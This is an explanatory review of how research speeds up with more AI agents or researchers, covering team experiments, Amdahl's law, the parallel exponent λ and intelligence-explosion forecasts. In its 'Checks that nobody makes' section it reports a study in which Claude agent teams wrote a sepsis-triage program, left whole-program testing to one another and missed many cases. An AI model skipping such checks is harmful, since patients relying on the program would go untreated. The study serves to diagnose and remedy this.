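Four agents did as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, so they were about eight times as fast. The margins of error are around four points, so the exact speedup is uncertain, but it is plausibly more than fourfold. A single agent can get stuck improving one kind of solution, while a team starts with a wider variety. Going from four agents to eight added almost nothing after the first few hours.

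Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores, where N is the number of agents and t the time in hours:

P = 100g/(g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

For 24 hours, it gives a score of 74 with eight agents and 77 with 16. The second figure is a guess about a team larger than any tested.

Sharing solutions was essential to finding better ones. Eight agents that couldn't see one another's solutions improved quickly but levelled off, reaching 65.2 after 72 hours, compared with 63.5 for one agent. They found a solution of about the same quality as the single agent's, but sooner.

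In *AIRA2*, adding agents also meant adding hardware. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead gave a single agent and a group of four the same total monetary budget. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Four sharing agents with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (score in thousands) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
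| Optimization problem (score) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Speeding up a program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Separate agents brought no gain in training the language model. But four agents working at once can spend the same amount of money in roughly a quarter of the time, so they might still have reached the same result sooner.

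The resets in the last column deleted everything except the best solution so far. Without them, agents made more cautious changes as their record of past attempts grew, and their typical edit on the contest problem shrank from about 150 lines to 30. Resets also helped agents working alone. When a single agent had stopped improving, a reset led to a 4.5% gain, compared with 1.6% for continuing without one. For a sharing team, the gains were 9.2% and 1.4%. The last column therefore combines the benefits of sharing and resets. Before the first reset, the sharing team was 13% ahead of the separate agents on the optimization problem and slightly behind on the contest.

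### Waiting for experiments

Several other projects measured how many experiments a team completes, which is a weaker measure of how much it discovers. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents with different specialities ran experiments 8.0 times as fast as one agent, and ten generic agents ran them 7.4 times as fast. Both speedups were less than tenfold because the agents had to share GPUs, a job queue and a record of results.

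*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test in which only the number of GPUs changed, not the team. The task was again to improve the training of a small language model. With four GPUs instead of one, the average time per experiment fell by a factor of 2.18. By Amdahl's formula, about 28% of the time on one GPU was serial, meaning that more GPUs couldn't shorten it. This was mostly the agents' own reasoning, since each training run lasted only a few minutes.

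In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), more than a thousand agent sessions competed for GPUs. About five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time, because each agent kept its GPU reserved while it prepared its program on an ordinary processor. After the developers moved this preparation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same GPUs. Adding agents instead would probably only have lengthened the queue. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each extra agent came with its own robot, and larger teams found a reliable way to control the robots much sooner.

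*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on web programming tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as agents were added. The low average may only mean that each agent had less to do, and tokens don't measure finishing time or the quality of the program, so this result doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

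### How alike the agents' ideas are

Trammell thinks the blind spots that identical copies share severely limit current AI teams, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Kim and colleagues measured how similar the agents' outputs were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Separate workers averaged 0.48 and debating workers 0.50, so copies that never communicated produced outputs almost as similar as those of copies that did. Workers under a lead, which gave them different parts of the task, averaged 0.41. Without a comparable measurement for human teams, it is hard to tell whether these figures are high.

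Communication can narrow the range of ideas further. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that agents' proposals become more alike as soon as they read one another's full solutions. The data scientists who copied the same early model had a similar problem. Tan and colleagues argue that in short projects this effect outweighs the benefit of spreading improvements, but that in long projects with reliable scoring, the benefit has time to build up.

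Mixing models did little to help in Kim and colleagues' small test of 13 combinations on web searches. Mixed teams with a lead scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. Mixing changed the teams' ability as well as their variety, so the test can't show how equally good models that think differently would perform together.

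Giving copies different roles looks more promising. In *AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), four agents worked on speeding up programs that run on GPUs. On one program, four separate copies of GPT-6 Astra cut the running time to 8.8 milliseconds, copies that shared findings cut it to 7.4, and copies that also had distinct roles cut it to 6.4. With GPT-5.6 Luna, sharing alone made the result worse on two of the three programs where the agents succeeded. Sharing with roles gave the best result in all seven cases across the two models. But Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how different the agents' ideas were or give each arrangement the same computing budget, and they report no repeated runs.

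### Checks that nobody makes

Dividing a job can also leave part of it undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost an average of at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even if nobody else was treated.

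A single agent wrote a whole program for detecting sepsis, while in a team, a manager divided the program among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but five points or less with two less capable models. Missing cases also saves money, so the teams had chosen a different tradeoff between detection and savings rather than simply written worse programs.

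Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. The coders mostly kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed cases, and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The table shows how much several changes improved on the ordinary team in the same analysis.

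| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) |
| Written safety requirements | 15 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26 |
| Written requirements and a responsible coder | 32 |

Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The responsible coder could change any file, and teams that had one tested the whole program more often. The written requirements didn't increase testing but seem to have made the coders more cautious. A responsible coder can test the finished program only when the other parts are ready, so having one adds a step to the longest chain of dependent tasks.

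The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap there was only three points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models. Combining the two remedies again worked best, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. Teams showed the same lack of checking, but this consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

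## How much faster research goes with more researchers

Economists usually describe how much a field gains from extra researchers with a single number, the parallel exponent λ (lambda). With N times as many researchers, the field advances N^λ times as fast. Doubling the researchers doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent covers every kind of loss, including duplicated work, coordination and steps that have to wait for other steps.

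### Stepping on toes and fishing out

The rule goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. A leading growth model of the time made the economy's growth rate proportional to the amount of research. But as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, research had expanded even faster than the population over the previous century, and growth had not sped up. Jones's modified model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation, which makes the growth rate of technology

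g = δL^λ / A^β

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ represents "stepping on toes", the duplication and coordination problems that arise when many people work at the same time. The exponent β represents "fishing out", the tendency for ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which would slow even a lone researcher.

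If λ is 0.5, a field that suddenly has 100 times as many researchers advances ten times as fast at first. It then reaches the harder ideas sooner, so the speedup shrinks.

### Why growth data give only a ratio

In Jones's model, technology can grow at a steady rate only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Its growth rate then equals λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Data on steady growth can therefore be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, but not λ itself. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 1/3 for this ratio, and points out that the two exponents could both be very low or both be very high.

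The difference matters a great deal when the number of researchers jumps. Suppose the number has been growing by 3% a year and technology by 1%. The table shows what happens in Jones's model if the number of researchers suddenly increases 100-fold and then keeps growing by 3% a year.

| | λ = 0.9, β = 2.7 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology before the jump | 1% a year | 1% a year |
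| Growth just after the jump | 63% a year | 4% a year |
| Time for technology to double | 3 years | 22 years |
| Eventual level, compared with no jump | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |

The ratio determines how far the extra researchers eventually advance the field, and λ determines how quickly. Without the jump, technology would take 70 years to double.

Some economists defend a more extreme reading of the same history, in which both exponents are effectively zero. On this reading, growth has stayed constant because ideas aren't getting harder to find and extra researchers add nothing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, faces the same difficulty with AI research, where data can identify λ only jointly with other parameters.

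A sudden change in the number of researchers would separate the two effects if nothing else changed at the same time. That condition is hard to meet, because a war or an investment boom that brings in researchers usually also brings money, equipment and different problems.

### Estimates of λ

Economists have nevertheless published many estimates. These varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge, so Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined them in a statistical review, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*.

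Ho and Whitfill estimated both exponents for AI from the history of three subfields, measuring research labour by the number of different authors who had published in each. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect.

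Researchers might help one another that much, but there are other explanations. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so better hardware may have produced some of the progress credited to the authors. Chan and colleagues warn that this would inflate estimates of λ/β, and it could inflate λ in the same way. Counting authors may also miss contributors in neighbouring fields. Even the ratio is very uncertain, with 90% intervals that together run from about 0.4 to 3.2.

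In the ten GitHub projects that Hoess and colleagues reanalysed, the number of saved changes grew with team size at a rate that corresponds to a λ between 0.46 and 0.54. This is only a rough indication, because saved changes are a poor measure of progress and a research field, unlike a single project, also loses some effort to duplicated discoveries.

### The power rule and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law also predicts diminishing returns, but along a different curve. The table compares a λ of 0.5 with a serial fraction of 2%, measured on one worker.

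| Times as many researchers | Speedup with λ = 0.5 | Speedup under Amdahl's law, 2% serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

The power rule gives a smaller speedup than Amdahl's law at first, but it has no ceiling. The two curves cross at 2,401 researchers, where both give a speedup of 49. Beyond that point, adding researchers gains almost nothing under Amdahl's law, while under the power rule every hundredfold increase in researchers makes research ten times faster.

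Under Amdahl's law, the value of λ that describes the effect of a small increase in workers falls as the team grows. With a 2% serial fraction, it is 0.98 for a single worker, 0.5 for a team of 49 and 0.05 for a team of 1,000. An estimate of λ from small teams could therefore be far too high for large ones. A constant λ is a reasonable summary of past data only if the field has stayed within a range of sizes where λ hardly changes, and automating research could take it well outside that range.

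### The values forecasters use

Forecasters need λ to estimate what would happen if AI systems did the work of AI researchers. In the usual model, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Forecasters call this AI-driven acceleration an intelligence explosion.

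Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set λ at 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for its value. They multiply it by 0.5, their assumption for the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than from computing power for experiments. The result, 0.3, is the exponent for adding researchers without adding chips, which means that ten times as much parallel labour only doubles the pace of progress. Their range for this exponent is 0.15 to 0.6, so tenfold labour could multiply the pace by 1.4 to 4.

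The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has tested such values by comparing a larger team with a faster one. If λ is 0.4, 1,000 average researchers at an AI company achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast, which Greenblatt finds implausible. But the same value makes 1,000 researchers equal to 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which he finds reasonable. So 0.4 may be too low for the whole range from one researcher to 1,000 but about right for enlarging a team that is already big, which is what we would expect if λ falls with team size. Greenblatt's median estimate for the team sizes that matter is about 0.55.

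*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, and the AI Futures Model, another forecast, uses 0.5. The table shows how much faster research would go under each value.

| λ | Source | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Ho and Whitfill, average for three AI subfields | 631 | about 400,000 |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 32 | 1,000 |
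| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | 16 | 251 |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt | 13 | 158 |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Model | 10 | 100 |

The forecasters' numbers are mostly judgements and may not all measure the same thing. An estimate that also accounts for the shortage of computing power for experiments should be lower than one that accounts only for the difficulty of working in parallel.

These differences affect when an explosion would happen more than whether it would. Using Ho and Whitfill's averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and that nothing else slows progress. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If λ were 0.5 and β were reduced to keep their ratio the same, that figure would be 91%, and the tenfold rise would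 take about 3.7 years.

Tadepalli objects to a different feature of Jones's rule, which is that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Suppose an outstanding researcher advances a field 30 times as fast as one student would. With λ at 0.5, 900 students would match that pace. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that's right, the number of AI copies is a poor guide to progress until each copy is good enough for the hardest parts of the work.

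### A ceiling on usable researchers

Jones's rule also allows research to go at any speed, given enough people. With λ at 0.5, about 2.8 billion times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of improving a robot factory so that it produces robots more quickly or cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

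Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps people or AI systems divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at the same time. So would better software for coordinating AI agents. Either the number of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer, limits the effective amount of research.

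Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, its tools can support 10,000, and λ is 0.5 below that ceiling. Growing to 10,000 researchers makes progress 3.2 times as fast. Growing to a million would make it 32 times as fast under Jones's rule, but the ceiling keeps the speedup at 3.2 until somebody develops better tools. Unlike Amdahl's limit for a fixed job, this ceiling can rise, but raising it takes research that is subject to the same ceiling.

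Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited research more than the difficulty of working in parallel did. If so, historical data would show little sign of the ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up research, even if that ceiling became the main obstacle once AI multiplied the number of researchers.

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion, made for example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), relies on evidence that feedback from better AI could overcome diminishing returns. In Trammell's model, such evidence can still rule an explosion out. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, automation won't cause an explosion without additional inputs. But if software has improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly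 the ceiling rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | The explosion happens as in the usual model |
| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating |

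An earlier sketch by Trammell and Korinek, in which the highest possible growth rate depends on the level of technology, shows why small differences matter. Suppose researchers are so plentiful that progress always runs at this maximum, and technology at first doubles in a year. If the maximum never changes, technology keeps doubling every year. If each doubling raises the maximum by 10%, the second doubling takes 0.91 years and the third 0.83, and technology in the model becomes infinite after 11 years. If each doubling raises it by 40%, this happens after 3.5 years. Trammell and Korinek say one can only speculate about how the maximum depends on technology.

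No real technology reaches infinity, and Ord treats the date when a model predicts infinite progress as a time by which some other limit must have taken over. Ord also shows that a model can reach infinity only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new AI system took at least a month to build, progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not become infinite, however many researchers there were.

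Chan and colleagues warn that the standard models may fail for very large amounts of research labour, citing Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Economists have checked these models mainly against growth of a few percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a milder version of the same idea, in which AI researchers take on the easily divided tasks first, so each further addition to the workforce is harder to use. λ would then fall as the workforce grows, but would not necessarily create a ceiling.

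### Copies that share everything

AI systems might have a higher ceiling than people. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and project record, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but not to remove the ceiling. Trammell and Korinek suggest that building a larger system instead of running more copies might raise λ, because the parts of one system can communicate much faster than separate human brains can.

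Trammell doesn't expect the blind spots that copies of an AI model share today to be permanent, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a human brain. Developers could eventually create teams more varied than any group of people by training copies differently and letting them keep learning from different work.

Better coordination would not shorten experiments whose steps depend on one another. A company also could not avoid the sequence by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many, so researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion parameters, each of which can be only 0 or 1. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

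### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes estimating the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. One suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Every group would start from the same point, so the comparison would help distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The experimenters could find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or delay one another, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

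The *AIRA2* experiment was a small version of this, and going from four agents to eight added little. We can't tell from that result whether four agents were close to a general limit, because the score is capped at 100 and each further point may be harder to gain. The experiment also used well-defined competitions with automatic scoring, which are easier to divide than most research.

*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* also suggests studying the improvements already made to NanoGPT's training. If each one helps regardless of the others, different researchers could have found them all at the same time. If many help only when combined with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find those in sequence, however many people were looking.

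## Whether the unaccelerated parts of research cap the speedup

AI could multiply the number of researchers without speeding up everything else research needs, such as computing power, training data and human approval. By Amdahl's law, the parts that stay slow would then limit the overall speedup of research.

### Newman's objection

Steve Newman made this argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025), a response to the AI 2027 forecast. The forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI or extra computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work. The last column of the table divides the first estimate by the second.

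| Milestone already reached | Time to the next one, people alone | Speedup from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

About 117 years of work would therefore take less than two years. After the last stage, when AI is far better than people at every kind of thinking, the forecast speedup is 2,000-fold.

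A 250-fold speedup is possible only if at most 0.4% of the work continues at the old pace, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if at most 0.05% does. Newman imagines that AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helped with ten of them, the speedup couldn't exceed 100-fold. Researchers have to design and run experiments, collect and clean data, design tests and carry out safety checks. Newman expects some of these activities to be much harder to automate than others.

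### Replies and concessions

Greenblatt replied that the milestones already include the slowest tasks. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do the whole job of the best human researcher, so an AI that was useless for ten of the 200 activities wouldn't have reached the milestone.

Another reply was that faster minds shorten serial work. The forecast's AI researchers are 30 times as numerous as the human ones and also work 30 times as fast. Even if they were no better than people at Newman's ten activities and extra copies didn't help, they would still finish those activities in a thirtieth of the time, which would raise the limit on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. This applies only to steps that the AI performs.

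Greenblatt also gave the example of pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. Greenblatt would expect a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, to make progress more than 1,000 times faster. If AI research can't speed up this much, the reason must be a shortage of something other than thinking, most likely computing power for experiments.

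Choosing better experiments can also make up for slow steps. Suppose researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments, and AI can't shorten that half. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to a factor of two. But if AI also chose experiments that were three times as informative, progress could be up to six times as fast, because the same progress would take a third as many experiments. Newman accepted that this can happen but doubted that good choices could compensate for every slow activity, and expected AI to learn to choose experiments well only at a late stage.

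In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman admitted misreading the milestones and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached them. But AI that meets the milestones would be broadly capable, so it may take longer to build, and its developers would have only weaker AI to help them while building it. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts, and noted that nobody had published a full list of the activities involved in developing a new model.

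The bottleneck comes at an earlier stage, when AI can do only some of the work and Amdahl's law applies in full. The forecasters' newer AI Futures Model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because it projects smaller speedups before that point.

### Computing power as the scarce input

Economists often use the CES formula (for "constant elasticity of substitution") when two inputs can partly replace each other. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

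Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is AI labour, all measured as multiples of their starting levels. The weight α sets how much computing power matters compared with labour. The exponent ρ describes how easily either input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the lower ρ is, the more the scarcer input determines Y.

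With computing power fixed at K = 1 and ρ = −1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/L)

This is Amdahl's law, with α as the serial fraction and L as the number of workers. For any negative ρ, the term with L shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y can't exceed α^(1/ρ). The table shows the pace of progress when the two inputs have equal weight.

| ρ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
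|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |

The last three rows differ by less than a factor of two with 100 times the labour, but by a factor of about 40 with a million times the labour. Measurements made while the number of researchers changes only modestly therefore provide little evidence about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

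### Evidence on ρ

According to Davidson, published estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup to a factor of between about 2 and 100. The research group Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which gives a limit of about 6.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods ρ seems closer to zero, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human companies take years to do this, but Davidson suggests fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

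Another objection is that research needs experiments, not computing power itself. If better algorithms halve the computing power an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A sceptic could answer that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and grow along with the models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough computing power to run fell over the previous decade without slowing algorithmic progress. But small experiments can't answer every question. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which were probably too weak to learn the skill.

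Davidson also argues that a limit below ten is implausible because unlimited labour could find many ways to save computing power. This is a judgement about the size of the limit, not independent evidence for it. Davidson's range for ρ is −0.2 to 0. In that range, limited computing power hardly slows the early stages of an intelligence explosion but may stop the later ones.

The spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 doesn't clearly show whether computing power would cap the speedup. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies didn't shift their budgets towards researchers, which suggests that computing power and research labour can easily replace each other. But experiments close to the size of the largest models became more expensive, and if research needs those experiments, the same budgets suggest that research labour can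 hardly replace them. The underlying figures also involve a lot of guesswork.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research sectors that make one another more productive. In a simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Newman doubts AI can meet a similar condition.

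### How many tasks AI takes over

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Jones whose growth model introduced λ) applies a similar formula to the individual tasks in a research project. The parameter θ plays the role of ρ, and Amdahl's law again corresponds to θ = −1. Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. However, the study measured differences between the people on each team, not between machines.

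Suppose θ is −1 and a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines. If the machines became infinitely productive at their existing tasks, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.5. The laboratory would no longer need its machine budget and could move it to the remaining tasks, which would give another factor of 1.5 and make research 2.25 times as fast overall.

Having AI take over more of the human tasks has a much larger effect. The table shows the maximum speedup for the same laboratory if AI is infinitely good at everything it does.

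| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that doing one task much faster does little to speed up a whole field. But it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do nearly all the tasks, and the AI 2027 forecasters define their milestones in those terms. The speedup should also vary by field, since drug development, unlike pure mathematics, depends on physical experiments.

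### From coding to research taste

The AI Futures Model combines several of these ideas. It adds up human and AI labour on each coding task, then combines the tasks with a ρ of −2, so the least automated ones matter most. It applies its λ of about 0.5 to the result. It then combines this labour with computing power, using a ρ of about −0.155, to get experiment throughput, roughly how much experimenting the company can do. Finally, it multiplies throughput by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

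With unlimited coding labour, the forecasters' 90% range for the pace of progress is 2 to about 200 times the starting pace. Research taste isn't subject to this limit on what coding labour can add, because the model applies taste afterwards. A researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. If the pattern continued, an AI three times as far above the median would have about 51 times the median taste (3.7³), but nobody has data on taste at that level. With one forecaster's settings, better taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of simulations.

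### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to avoid choosing a formula by comparing three companies with the same total computing power but different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mixture | Equal to the world's 100 best |
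| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one. The post argues that if SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp, AutomatedCorp should achieve much more than NormalCorp. It estimates that NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 20 times as much as NormalCorp.

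The staff numbers account for the growing difficulty of working in parallel. With a λ of 0.7, going from 800 people to 4,000 gives a factor of about 3.1, and with a λ of 0.3, going from 4,000 to 200,000 gives about 3.2.

The comparison might still be lopsided for other reasons. SlowCorp would spend much of its week getting started, and losing the few best researchers may do more harm than adding thousands of equally good ones does good. NormalCorp may also have balanced its spending on staff and chips, in which case cutting either one a hundredfold would hurt far more than increasing it a hundredfold would help. The post's reply is that today's balance is unlikely to be special, because computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. The comparison can't settle the question for someone with no intuition about how SlowCorp would do, but it makes it harder to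 believe that slower researchers would be crippling while faster ones would barely help.

### Training runs and experiments

The post also sets aside one advantage of AutomatedCorp. In 50 years, AutomatedCorp could train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. A real company would have to do the same training in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the training can be split efficiently across that many.

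Training consists of a chain of steps. In each one, the computer processes a batch of text, estimates how to change the model's parameters to improve its predictions, and makes a small change. The next step needs the changed parameters. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate, so the model needs fewer steps. But once the estimate is nearly exact, enlarging the batch further saves almost nothing. A common simplified formula is

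steps = S × (1 + C/B)

where S is the smallest possible number of steps, B is the batch size and C is the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum. Suppose S is 10,000 and C is 9 million tokens. A batch of 1 million tokens then requires 100,000 steps. With nine times as many chips and a batch nine times as large, training takes 20,000 steps and finishes five times sooner. With 90 times as many chips it takes 11,000 steps and finishes only 9.1 times sooner. This is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 10%, measured on the smallest batch.

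Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment run faster. To a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a one-week experiment would feel like almost a year. AI researchers could use that time to plan or to study other experiments in more detail. They could also run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early. How much time smaller and shorter experiments save depends on how often they give the same answer as large, long ones.

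### Human review

People may also keep some steps for themselves. In Liang's novelty-bottleneck model, a person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output and correct mistakes, and this work grows in proportion to the size of the task. In one simulation, an agent that could guess 99% of what the person wanted reduced human effort about 17-fold compared with one that could guess none of it. Most of the remaining effort was checking.

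Liang also considers teams of people who each direct AI agents and have to fit their results together. With the values Liang chose, agents that multiply each person's output by ten reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18. The project still takes 55% as long, because faster agents produce more work for everyone else to integrate.

These results depend on people continuing to review a fixed share of the work. Liang accepts that automatic tests or formal proofs could greatly reduce checking, and that an agent able to learn during a task might need much less guidance. An AI company under competitive pressure could also review less, which would remove the bottleneck but let more mistakes go undetected.

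AI currently automates some parts of research much more than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

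If the tasks that agents finished took no time and the others took as long as before, the speedup would be at most 1.9 times at a 46% success rate and 1.3 times at 23%. This is a rough illustration, because the rates are shares of tasks, not of hours, and a failed attempt can save time or waste it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

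### The same capability sooner, or more directions at once

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability concern fixed-size speedup. AI 2027 starts with 95 years of work and estimates how soon AI could finish it, so every training run, experiment and review on the longest chain of dependent steps adds to the total time. Gustafson's law would describe a company that used its AI researchers to explore many more directions in the same year. The company could learn much more without reaching the next milestone much sooner.

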